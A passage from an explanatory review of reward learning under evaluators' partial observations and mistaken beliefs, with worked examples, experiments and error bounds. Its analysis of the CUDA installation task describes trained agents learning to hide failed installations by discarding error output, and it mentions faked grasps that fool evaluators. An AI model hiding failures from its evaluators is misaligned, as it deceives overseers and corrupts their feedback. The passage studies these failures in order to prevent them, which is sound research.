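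Minimax regret gives no guidance until the developer bounds the rewards, because every policy's regret could be arbitrarily large. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a trusting evaluator's choices imply that a grasp can be better than a hover by as much as 1 but worse by at most 0.25, so the agent strongly favours grasping. With the sceptical evaluator, either action could be better by as much as 1, so the agent has no reason to favour either.

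*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops the worst-case approach for reward learning in general. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the compatible set, which leaves the developer with no estimate of how wrong the result could be. Their framework chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss and reports that loss, which measures how uninformative the feedback was for the intended use. The framework could accommodate belief-aware comparisons, because each known choice frequency gives a linear equation that the reward must satisfy, like the one for the robot hand.

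In one simulated example, a person named Alice values three kinds of objects on a road, and the goal is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of feedback narrow the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. The true answer is 0.39. An arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The guarantee holds but is weak, since the interval includes zero and so does not settle which policy Alice prefers. The rewards are also assumed to lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm only compares two given policies rather than searching for the best one.

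That search is hard. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that faces a finite list of candidate environments, which may differ in their rewards. The paper proves that finding a single policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Its exact algorithm works on benchmark problems, but to use it here, a developer would first have to replace the unlimited range of compatible rewards with a short list.

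For language models, Wang and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. They assume that the true reward lies within a fixed distance of the learned one and guard against the worst regret in that range. The correction is then a simple bonus added to the reward during training. On their benchmark, a separate reward model stood in for true quality, and the method's peak score was 1.43. Two standard training algorithms reached 1.27 and 1.20, and guarding against the worst value instead of the worst regret reached only 0.79. This suggests that excessive caution is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. But their range is equally wide for every response, whereas the ambiguity is unlimited in a few directions and absent in others. A range wide enough to cover the doubt about hovers would also include rewards that the feedback had already ruled out.

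Developers can also train several reward models on the same feedback and treat disagreement among them as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average that grows with the spread. In belief-aware learning, the feedback provides no information along the ambiguous directions, so a simple stepwise fit leaves each model's starting values there unchanged. Models with different starting values would disagree about hovers and so reveal the problem, but the size of their disagreement would reflect only how much those starting values varied. If all the models started from zero, they would agree about hovers even though the feedback gave no evidence for their shared score.

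Even when caution leads to good behaviour, the learner may not know what the evaluator values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about learning the values that should guide the allocation of donor hearts. Low regret over one set of available policies does not show that the learned values are accurate, and the low-regret guarantee generally does not carry over to another set. For example, if the robot's gripper broke, a learner that had sensibly chosen grasping might still not know whether to hover or pull back.

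### Showing the evaluator something else

The most direct remedy is to change what the evaluator sees. Suppose a second camera films the robot hand from the side, so that the evaluator can recognise a hover. This adds a row to the belief matrix with a 1 under "hover" and zeros elsewhere. Comparing such a clip with a visible miss shows that a hover and a miss are worth the same, and the equation from the front camera then gives the value of a grasp. The white lines that the OpenAI researchers added to their scene similarly made hovers look different from grasps.

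Once the value of a hover is known, the software can score every recorded trajectory, including those that evaluators saw only from the front, so the developer doesn't need the second camera for every clip. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few full observations with many partial ones, which are easier to collect, as an alternative to modelling the belief, but the two approaches also work together. Each new kind of observation adds one row to B and can remove at most one dimension of the ambiguity. A task with fifty independent directions of ambiguity therefore needs at least fifty new kinds of observation, or assumptions that replace them.

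More comparisons of the same kind would not help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related result from small simulated tasks in which the teacher saw everything. How far feedback narrowed down the reward depended on the layouts of the environments the teacher judged, not on the amount of feedback. An evaluator with a partial view may also be unable to tell two informative trajectories apart.

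This affects methods for choosing what to compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers the policies that could still be optimal given the feedback so far, and gives conditions under which comparing trajectories from these policies bounds the total regret. The approach is attractive here because it ignores ambiguity that could not affect the agent's best behaviour. But the result assumes that evaluators' choices follow the true returns. For the robot hand, the policies that could still be optimal are grasping and hovering, and an evaluator using the front camera would choose each equally often, no matter how many comparisons they made. The developer would have to choose the camera view as well as the pair of trajectories, so that the evaluator can tell the two policies apart.

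If someone can inspect the situation before deployment, the developer can also prepare more than one policy. Lutz and colleagues study this case and find that adding a second policy gives the largest reduction in worst-case regret on all their benchmarks, often bringing it to nearly zero. Two policies are enough for the robot hand because, under every compatible reward, either grasping or hovering is best. The developer could choose between them after seeing a hover clearly from the side.

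In small simulated tasks, researchers could test such choices. Lang and Forré, who extend the notion of ambiguity to beliefs about features, suggest computing the ambiguity explicitly, then varying how much the evaluator sees to make it larger or smaller. In larger tasks, the developer would have to find the ambiguous directions without listing all trajectories. Each new view would also add a row of beliefs that the developer would have to know as exactly as the old ones.

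## Does accounting for the belief change what an agent learns?

Accounting for the belief changed what agents learned in the one direct test so far. Lang and colleagues trained agents with naive and belief-aware learning in four settings across two tasks. Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the settings, and naive learning found it in none. The tasks are small enough that one can write down every trajectory and every belief and work out why each method succeeded or failed.

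### Two installation tasks

In both tasks, an agent installs two software packages by typing commands. The evaluator sees only a log of the resulting messages. The agent takes at most three steps and may stop earlier.

In the CUDA task, the agent first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which always works. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on the card. This works with probability p if the drivers are installed and always fails otherwise. The agent can use the ordinary command or add `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages.

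| What happens | Reward | What appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The drivers install | 1 | Success message |
| CUDA installs, ordinary command | 10 | Success message |
| CUDA installs, errors discarded | 10 | The same success message |
| CUDA fails, ordinary command | −5 | Error message |
| CUDA fails, errors discarded | −5 − r | Nothing |
| The agent stops | 0 | Nothing |

The number r is an extra penalty for hiding a failure. If the log ends after the drivers' success message, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failed CUDA installation. The evaluator's suspicion, s, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

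In the NumPy task, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary command for installing NumPy logs only errors, so this time a missing message can mean success. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. The agent can instead choose verbose logging, which records successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long output and values a verbose success at 5 − r. If the log ends after Python's success message, NumPy may have installed quietly or the agent may have stopped. The evaluator's trust, t, is the probability they assign to a quiet installation.

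### When naive learning goes wrong

In the CUDA task, both commands produce the same log if the installation works, so only failures matter for the choice between them. A logged failure gives a total return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at

(1 − s) · 1 + s · (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r)

Naive learning credits the agent with what the evaluator expected, so hiding scores higher when 1 − s(5 + r) > −4, which means

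s < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that a silent log hides a failure would still teach the agent to hide failures, because they prefer a probable failure to a certain one and the extra penalty is too small to reverse that preference. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

Above the threshold, naive learning teaches the agent to try CUDA with the ordinary command. This is the best policy if p is above one third, because then 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive. If p is lower, the agent should stop after the drivers, but naive learning never teaches this as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while the hiding command leaves one only when CUDA fails and otherwise earns credit for a success. The agent therefore hides its failures if the evaluator is trusting, and openly attempts an installation that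 will probably fail if the evaluator is suspicious, because the attempt still scores better than a silent log.

In the NumPy task, naive learning misses the best policy at every level of trust. A silent log scores 5t more than a log that the evaluator knows to mean "Python only", where t is the evaluator's trust. The agent is certain to get 5t if it stops, but a quiet installation gets 5t only if it works and −1 otherwise, so stopping always scores higher. Verbose logging scores higher than stopping if t is below [p(6 − r) − 1]/5, which is 30% for p = 0.5 and r = 1.

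Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training naive learners with many penalties and beliefs, keeping p at 0.5. The CUDA results all matched the formula. The NumPy results matched except in four cases, where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop.

### The comparison with belief-aware learning

For the main comparison, Lang and colleagues simulated the evaluator, so they knew the belief matrix exactly. They also gave the software the exact probability of each choice instead of a sample of choices. The data covered all 28 pairs of the eight possible trajectories in the CUDA task.

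The software stored one reward for each state and fitted these rewards by logistic regression, lowering the cross-entropy loss described earlier, with or without the belief matrix. After 113,400 small adjustments, it used value iteration, a standard method for computing the best action in each state from the rewards. The researchers set r to 1 and ran each setting ten times. The ten runs of each setting all produced the same policy.

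The table shows what the agent did after installing the first package. The evaluator's errors are averages over the policy's possible outcomes. The last column, calculated from the rewards above, shows how much worse the policy was than the best one.

| Setting | Learning | Agent's action | Over-estimate | Under-estimate | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, suspicion 50% | Naive | Installs, hides errors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
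| | Belief-aware | Installs, hides errors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, suspicion 90% | Naive | Installs, logs errors | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| | Belief-aware | Stops | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, trust 90% | Naive | Stops | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| | Belief-aware | Installs quietly | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, trust 10% | Naive | Installs with verbose logging | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | Belief-aware | Installs quietly | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

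In all three successes, the evaluator underestimates the belief-aware agent. The gap is largest in the second CUDA setting, where the agent rightly stops but the evaluator is 90% sure that it hid a failure. The evaluator values this behaviour at −4.4, although its true value is 1. The evaluator would correctly value the naive agent's behaviour at −2.5, so a developer who judged the two methods by the evaluator's approval would choose the wrong one.

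The score of three to none is weak evidence of how often belief-aware learning would help in general, because all four settings come from the range where theory predicts that naive learning fails. With p = 0.5 and a suspicion above 83%, naive learning would have found the best policy in the CUDA task too.

### Why one case failed and another was lucky

Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first CUDA setting to ambiguity that remains even when the evaluator's belief is known. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the command hides errors, so a belief-aware learner can assign a large, imaginary bonus to successes where errors are hidden. An agent trained on those rewards would use the command that hides errors to collect the bonus.

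The silent logs leave another gap. By comparing a silent log with a logged failure, the evaluator reveals the value of

(1 − s) · [R(stop) − R(logged failure)] + s · [R(hidden failure) − R(logged failure)]

This is one equation for two unknown differences. A completely empty log leaves the evaluator with a similar doubt, since the agent may have done nothing, or it may have tried CUDA without the drivers and hidden the failure. Lang and colleagues simplify the task by making the evaluator equally suspicious of both logs, so the equation from the empty log repeats the first. If the levels of suspicion differed, unlimited comparisons would determine both differences, just as absences of different lengths separated sweeping from idling in the earlier robot example.

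The second CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, yet belief-aware learning found the best policy there. Lang and colleagues "consider this to be luck", but all ten runs gave the same result, which suggests that the fitting procedure consistently favoured certain rewards among those that fit the feedback.

A calculation with one added assumption shows how this could happen. Suppose the procedure finds the smallest rewards that explain the feedback, and an evaluator who sees that CUDA installed thinks the agent was equally likely to have used either command. The fitted rewards, measured against stopping, are then:

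| Outcome | True reward | Fitted, suspicion 50% | Fitted, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 10 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Logged failure | −5 | −3.1 | −6.0 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | −2.2 | −7.2 |

Both sets of fitted rewards reproduce the evaluator's choices exactly. At 50% suspicion, a hidden failure gets a higher reward than a logged one, so the agent hides its errors. At 90%, the software applies feedback on the silent log mostly to hidden failures, and a hidden failure correctly gets a lower reward than a logged one. Since CUDA installs only 10% of the time in this setting, trying to install it isn't worthwhile with either command, and the agent stops. The actual training procedure may not have reached these exact values, but they match both of its results. If this explanation is right, the success depended on how the procedure happened to fill a gap in the feedback, and a different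 procedure could have failed.

The NumPy task has no such gap. The evaluator can recognise a failed NumPy installation both with and without Python, and the difference in value between the two is the value of Python. Adding this to the value of doing nothing gives the value of stopping after Python. The software can then calculate how much more the silent log is worth than stopping, and dividing that difference by the evaluator's trust gives the value of a quiet installation. At 90% trust this is 4.5/0.9 = 5, and at 10% trust it is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

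### What the exact probabilities leave out

The experiment used exact probabilities. With real choices, dividing by a trust of 10% would multiply every error by ten. If the estimate of the silent log's value were off by 0.1, the estimate for a quiet installation could fall from 5 to 4, no better than verbose logging. Any larger error in that direction would lead the agent to choose verbose logging. With β = 1, the evaluator would have to compare the same pair of logs at least 400 times to reduce the typical chance error in their estimated difference to 0.1.

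Lang and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that when the model of the evaluator is correct, the same feedback can lead to a better policy, provided the remaining ambiguity does not prevent this. The simulated evaluator followed the assumed choice model exactly, and the software received that evaluator's true beliefs. A developer could not count on either condition with real people. The experiment also used a short list of state rewards, so it doesn't show whether the correction works when a large neural network must learn the reward from examples and apply it to new behaviour.

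### Later experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent on comparisons or ratings while explicitly modeling what the evaluator believed about unseen events. Lang and Forré describe the 2024 cases as "theoretical toy examples", and their paper extends the theory but adds no experiment.

The closest study, by Zolnouri and Cayci, tested how errors in the assumed beliefs affect the inferred reward. It used simulated tasks with 20 states, five actions and ten-step trajectories, and the reward depended on five unknown weights. The simulated evaluator chose according to the correct beliefs, but the software fitted the weights using beliefs that put some of the probability on the wrong states, with the average share set between 5% and 30%. They ran 100 trials for each combination of error level and number of comparisons, which ranged from 10 to 50,000.

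Zolnouri and Cayci found that more comparisons made the inferred weights more accurate but did not remove the effect of wrong beliefs, as their error bound had suggested. Larger belief errors generally led to larger errors in the weights, but the paper's main measure exaggerates this pattern. It counts mistakes more heavily when the belief error is larger, so the same mistake can count up to 2.7 times as much at a belief error of 30% as at 5%. With ordinary distance, the curves for different belief errors sometimes crossed, though worse beliefs still tended to produce less accurate weights.

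Separate simulations examined how an error in the software's model of the environment affects its beliefs. The researchers chose environments where their theory predicted that the resulting belief error would level off, and over 25 steps it did. They did not train an agent on the inferred rewards or compare the method with naive learning, so their results show how belief errors can affect the inferred reward, but not whether modelling beliefs improves behaviour.

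*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of belief, what evaluators think the agent is able to do. In its example, a car can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but an evaluator who wrongly assumes it will may teach a clumsy car to drive off the edge. In the paper's simulations, agents typically performed best when the evaluator's expectations were closest to a theoretical ideal that reflects what the agent can learn to do. The researchers changed the evaluator's belief but not how the software interprets the feedback.

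*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure of deception called belief misalignment, which agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the other measures tested. Training language models with this measure as a reward substantially reduced deception. But the method penalises deception directly and does not infer from feedback what an evaluator values.

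Li and colleagues object that belief-based methods require developers to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that this does not carry over to open-ended tasks where agents act and communicate in free-form language. The belief matrix for the CUDA task has only five rows and eight columns, but a realistic log could contain thousands of lines. Their alternative trains a second language model to read the agent's full trajectory and point out deception, so developers don't need to model what an evaluator who saw only part of it would believe. They tested it on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a simulated shopping task, it improved the rate of success without deception by 39.8% over the strongest competing method. The competitors were other reinforcement-learning and monitoring methods, so the experiment does not show how belief-aware learning would have performed.

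## Have such models worked with real people?

Models of false belief have helped software explain real people's behavior or assist them in several settings, but most of these people were acting for themselves rather than judging an agent. Walking to a restaurant, landing a simulated spacecraft or clicking on a search result depends on both what a person wants and what they believe, as an evaluator's choice does. The study closest to the evaluator's task had only 24 participants, who rated a robot that fetches coffee.

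### A detour past a closed restaurant

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person walking through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The person takes a longer route past the noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at the café. Software that assumes the person knew what was open will probably infer that they like the café best. It then has to explain the detour as random error or an attempt to avoid the donut shops. But if the person thought the noodle shop was open, they may have wanted noodles and settled for the café.

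How much the detour tells us about noodles depends on the belief. As a simplified version, suppose the detour costs the walker 1 unit of effort, and they can still go on to the café if the noodle shop turns out to be closed. The detour is then worth taking if

q · [U(noodles) − U(café)] > 1

where U is the worth of a meal and q is the probability, in the walker's mind, that the noodle shop is open. A walker who is 90% sure needs to prefer noodles by only about 1.1 units. One who thinks the chance is 10% needs to prefer them by 10 units, and one who knows the shop is closed would never make the detour for noodles.

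Evans and colleagues' software models many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about what is open, how easily they are tempted and how often they make random errors. Each walker is modelled as choosing by expected value given their beliefs, with some noise. The software calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed path, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of walker.

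The researchers then had 40 people write down why the walker might have made the detour, and 31 explain a different path, which ended at the farther of the two donut shops. Some suggested that the walker thought the noodle shop was open, or did not know about the nearer donut shop. For both paths, the three most plausible explanations were the same for people and the software, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

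Another experiment tested only temptation. Fifty people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54% of them still inferred that the walker preferred the café. The software assigned that preference a probability of 59%.

The walker was fictional, so there were no real tastes to check these explanations against. The experiments show that the software's explanations are much like a bystander's. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human opinion is one of their priorities for further work.

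### How people infer beliefs from behaviour

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) measured the bystander's reasoning in more detail in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to get lunch from one of three food trucks. He sees the Korean truck, walks past it and around a building to check a second parking spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this as a simple animation concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which was not on campus that day.

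In the researchers' model, the student sees what is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs about the trucks by Bayes' rule. He then picks a route by weighing the meal he expects against a small penalty for each step. To explain a path, the software runs this process for many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs, and assigns higher probability to those that make the path more likely.

Sixteen participants judged what the student wanted and what he had believed in 73 scenes. The table shows how closely four models matched their average answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

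| Model | Judgements of desires | Judgements of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model ruined its predictions about beliefs and also made its predictions about desires worse. Without false beliefs, the model cannot explain why the student walked past a truck and then came back to it. Movement cues alone matched the participants' judgements of belief roughly as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to the participants' own answers.

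Their second experiment is closer to the case of an evaluator with a partial view. Participants saw a walker's path but not the three food carts he was searching for, and had to work out where each cart stood. Across 19 scenes, their average answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the full model's.

This gives some support to Lang and colleagues' assumption that an evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule, which they use to derive a belief matrix. But the scenes allowed only 24 possible situations, and the participants had been told which food the walker preferred. Averages also hide individual errors, so a developer who assumed ideal reasoning could be right about a group's average but wrong about most of its members.

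### Landing a spacecraft under the wrong physics

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated a false belief from people's actions and used that estimate to help them. Participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed because they steered as if the game's gravity were weaker than it was.

The researchers knew the goal, so the software only had to find the belief. For a player with a known reward R, the worth of taking action a in state s is

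Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over next states s′

Here T̂ is the probability, accurate or not, that the player assigns to the action leading to s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The software searches for the T̂ that makes the player's actual button presses most likely, which means looking for physics under which the player's mistakes would have been sensible.

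A single landing site would not be enough to infer what a player believes about the game's physics, because the software could explain every button press by a belief that all buttons lead there. Reddy and colleagues used nine landing sites and looked for one set of beliefs about the physics that explained the flights to all of them.

Twelve people each played 45 episodes of a landing game with help from software and 45 without. The software chose among 100 random versions of the game's physics, and the version that fitted best ran more slowly than the real game. When a player pressed a button, the software calculated where the player expected the craft to go next, then took the action that would bring it closest to there under the real physics. With help, players landed more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried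 out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The software helped each player using physics estimated from earlier players' flights. The researchers later fitted each player's own flights and got the same result. The players therefore seem to have shared much the same misconception, at least as far as the researchers could tell using 100 candidates. If evaluators also share misconceptions, a developer may not need a separate belief model for each evaluator.

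It is less certain that the players believed the physics was slower, because someone with slow reactions would also fire the engines too late. Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the real physics may still plan with a simpler version of it. The study also compared playing with help only to playing without it. The craft flew 30% more slowly on average with help, so players may have done better partly because a slower craft is easier to land.

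The human study did not test whether a better model of belief reveals a person's values, because every participant had the same known goal. Reddy and colleagues tested this only with a simulated person, who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with a mistaken idea of what each button did. A standard method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct, but learned accurate rewards when the researchers gave it the belief they had estimated from tasks with known goals. Learning the belief and the rewards together worked much worse.

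Some false beliefs cause smaller errors. In the simulations of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward depended more on how much this belief changed their behaviour than on how wrong it was.

Reddy and colleagues assumed that each player's beliefs about the physics stayed fixed, but beliefs can also change with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of a person who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

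### Rating a robot one has misjudged

Wrong ideas about how a machine works can distort ratings too. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) gives the example of a waterproof robot that delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain would damage the robot may prefer it to stay under cover. Software that ignores this belief could learn that covered paths are good in themselves, and the robot would take them even in sunshine.

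Gong and Yu Zhang tested a correction on ratings from real people. The participants rated a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, it can either get wet or use an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a non-humanoid mobile robot, but both rated the same eight demonstrations. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12 in each after dropping those who failed an attention check or answered too fast.

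Before rating anything, the participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

Under the rules Gong set for the task, the humanoid was the less likely of the two to spill. The difference between the groups' beliefs was therefore the reverse of the true difference.

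Gong's software inferred from the ratings that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about the robot getting wet. Both inferences matched what the participants had said. A version that assumed the participants knew the true spill rates inferred that the humanoid group cared less about wetness. This is probably because approving of an umbrella is stronger evidence of concern about rain when the rater thinks the umbrella might cause a coffee spill. The second version treated the humanoid's umbrella as fairly safe, so it inferred little concern from the same approval.

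Of the studies with real people described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that modelling a belief can help recover values from ratings, but the evidence is thin. The study checked whether the software got the direction of two group differences right, and a guess would get each one right half the time. Nobody trained a robot on the inferred values to see whether participants liked the result. The participants were also mistaken about how the robot worked, not about events they had not seen.

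The method also depends on a particular assumption about ratings. Gong supposes that raters work out what they would expect the robot to do, given their values and beliefs, and then score how well its actions fit:

rating = highest rating × [π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

Here π is the probability that the rater's expected policy gives to each action. On a ten-point scale, a demonstration of four actions with a probability of 80% each would get an 8. If one of those actions had a probability of 10% instead, the rating would fall to 4.8. But some raters may care only about the result and be pleased by a clever move they did not expect, and this formula would not fit their ratings.

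Gong also extended the approach to pairwise comparisons, but tested that version with simulated evaluators only.

### What search engines learn from clicks

Search engines have a simpler version of the same problem, and far more data. An engine can use clicks to learn which results are relevant, but a user who did not click on a result may never have looked at it. Treating every click as a vote for relevance therefore favours results that were already near the top. A basic click model separates the two causes:

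P(click) = P(user looks at this position) × P(result seems relevant to a user who looks)

If a result always appears in the same place, a low click rate could come from low relevance or from few users looking there. Moving the result separates the two factors, because its relevance stays the same. Suppose 30% of users click a result when it is in first place and 6% click it when it is in fifth place. If looking depends only on position, users look at fifth place one fifth as often as first place.

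Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, estimate the chance that a user looks at each position in the search results by randomly swapping lower results into the top position. This makes the rankings worse for users, so they do it only in a small pilot experiment. They then divide each click by the chance that the user looked at that position. If users look at the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there counts as ten. On average, this makes up for the relevant results that users missed. The method substantially improved the results of a working search engine.

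The correction works only if every relevant result has some chance of being looked at. If users never reach the fiftieth result, it has no clicks to reweight. Belief-aware learning has a similar limit when the evaluator can never recognise hovers.

Search users see only a result's title and summary before they decide whether to click. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) therefore models separately whether the user looked at a result, whether it looked relevant, and whether the page satisfied them. In the model, users read down the list and click on any result that looks relevant. They stop when a page satisfies them, and otherwise go on to the next result with a fixed probability, for which 90% fitted the data best. A later click further down the list is therefore evidence that the earlier page did not satisfy the user, even though its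 summary looked relevant.

Chapelle and Zhang's model also accounts for the influence of neighbouring results. One address for the social network MySpace got clicks in 97% of searches when it came first, but only 11% when it came second, typically below the site's British version. A model with a fixed effect for each position used the lower placements to predict a click rate of 21% in first place. Chapelle and Zhang's model predicted 95%, because it allowed for users who had already found what they wanted.

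To check the inferred relevance, Chapelle and Zhang compared it with the judgements of professional editors on 3,153 queries, using 44.5 million search sessions. On a subset of queries with enough data, the model scored 0.748 for ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, against 0.705 for the fixed-position model. Separating how relevant a result seemed from how relevant it was accounted for little of this gain. Without that separation, the model scored 0.744, which was not significantly different from 0.748.

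The separation helped more when they also modelled clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on the link to the next page of results. The score then rose to 0.765, against 0.756 without the separation, a significant difference. A click on "next" suggests that the last page the user opened was not good enough, so these clicks gave the model better evidence about what users thought of a page after opening it.

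Even so, the model's ranking differed from the editors' for 20% of pairs of results, partly because clicks still mostly reflected how results looked. For example, people searching for travel insurance often clicked on well-known brands, although smaller specialist companies were more relevant.

Clicks are easier to interpret than an evaluator's ratings. A search engine can move a result without changing it, so it can randomise positions to measure how often people look at each one. A user who clicks also sees the actual page, and what they do next depends on it. An evaluator who approves a fake grasp usually never finds out that it was fake, so their later behaviour doesn't correct the first impression. Search engines also have millions of sessions to learn from and can use editors' judgements as a check.

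### What carries over to ratings

A demonstration can reveal a belief because it contains many actions that all depend on it. The food-truck student walks around the building, which shows what he expected, and then turns back, which shows that he was wrong. A lander player presses many buttons in each of dozens of flights. A rating is a single number, and different beliefs can produce the same one. An evaluator who rates a clip of the robot hand at 0.8 may be certain that they saw a grasp worth 0.8, or 80% sure that they saw one worth 1.

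Ratings from real people also vary for reasons that nobody has modelled. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of simulated robots, and they often gave different ratings to movements with similar returns. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, so the variation did little harm there. The study did not model the raters' beliefs, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether people differed in what they valued, what they thought they saw or how they used the scale.

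Developers could still use the lander study's method of estimating people's beliefs in cases where their values are already known. For the robot hand, they could film some grasps and hovers from the side, so that evaluators can tell them apart. Suppose evaluators value a clear grasp at 1, a clear hover at 0 and the ambiguous front view at 0.8. If they average over the possibilities, they believe there is an 80% chance that the front view shows a grasp.

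The estimate would be useful only if evaluators kept the same belief afterwards, but seeing hovers from the side might make them more suspicious of the front view. The method also needs a way to show each possibility plainly, and there is no equivalent of a side view for a mathematical proof that the evaluator does not understand.

To help find out whether evaluators noticed a particular line of the log, a developer could randomly show them the same run with or without it. If the ratings differ, evaluators took the line into account. But this would not show what they thought had happened when the line was missing.

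If evaluators can replay a clip, switch cameras or open an error log, developers could also record these actions along with the final rating. The actions may show what the evaluators suspected, much as the student's walk around the building did. For example, an evaluator who opens the error log after seeing a silent installation probably thought a hidden failure was possible.

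## What does it cost to assume the wrong belief?

Any belief matrix that a developer writes down for real people will be partly wrong. Questionnaires and side views can narrow down what evaluators conclude from a clip, but they don't supply exact probabilities. The harm from these errors depends mainly on how well the evaluators can tell outcomes apart. Small mistakes about their beliefs do little harm if they can do this well, but can change which behaviour looks best if they barely can.

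### A guarantee for small errors

Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the belief matrix lead to small errors in the inferred return, under some conditions. The ambiguity has to be zero. The developer uses B + Δ instead of the true matrix B. The software has unlimited comparisons, so it knows the evaluator's expected returns, and it picks the return function G̃ that comes closest to reproducing them with the wrong matrix. If Δ is small enough, then

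‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖G‖ · Q

The double bars measure size. The size of a return function is the square root of the sum of its squared returns, and the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers. The software's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most the same amount, so the policy it ranks highest is worse than the best one by at most twice that amount.

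Q depends only on the true matrix and the task:

Q = XY · (12XY² + 1)

Y is the size of B, and X is the size of (BᵀB)⁻¹, counting only return functions that state rewards can produce. A large Q usually comes from a large X. X equals 1 divided by the square of the smallest factor by which B stretches any such return function. If two observations lead the evaluator to almost the same conclusions, even a big difference in return has only a small effect on the evaluator's choices. To recover the difference, the software has to magnify that effect, which also magnifies any mistake in the belief matrix.

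In the earlier example with two actions, the evaluator is two-thirds confident that the action they see is the real one. B therefore shrinks the difference between the actions to a third of its size, which gives X = 9, Y = 1 and Q = 981. The theorem covers mistakes of up to about 1.4 percentage points in the evaluator's confidence. To guarantee an error smaller than the returns, the developer would have to know that confidence to within 0.05 points. For square, invertible matrices, Lang and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which replaces Q with 2 · ‖B‖ · ‖B⁻¹‖², or 18 in this example. With that bound, knowing the confidence to within 2.8 points would be enough for the same guarantee.

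Both bounds are cautious. With only two actions one can calculate the error directly. If the true confidence is p and the developer assumes q, the software multiplies the real gap between the actions by (2p − 1)/(2q − 1). The table shows what happens when the developer's figure is one percentage point too low:

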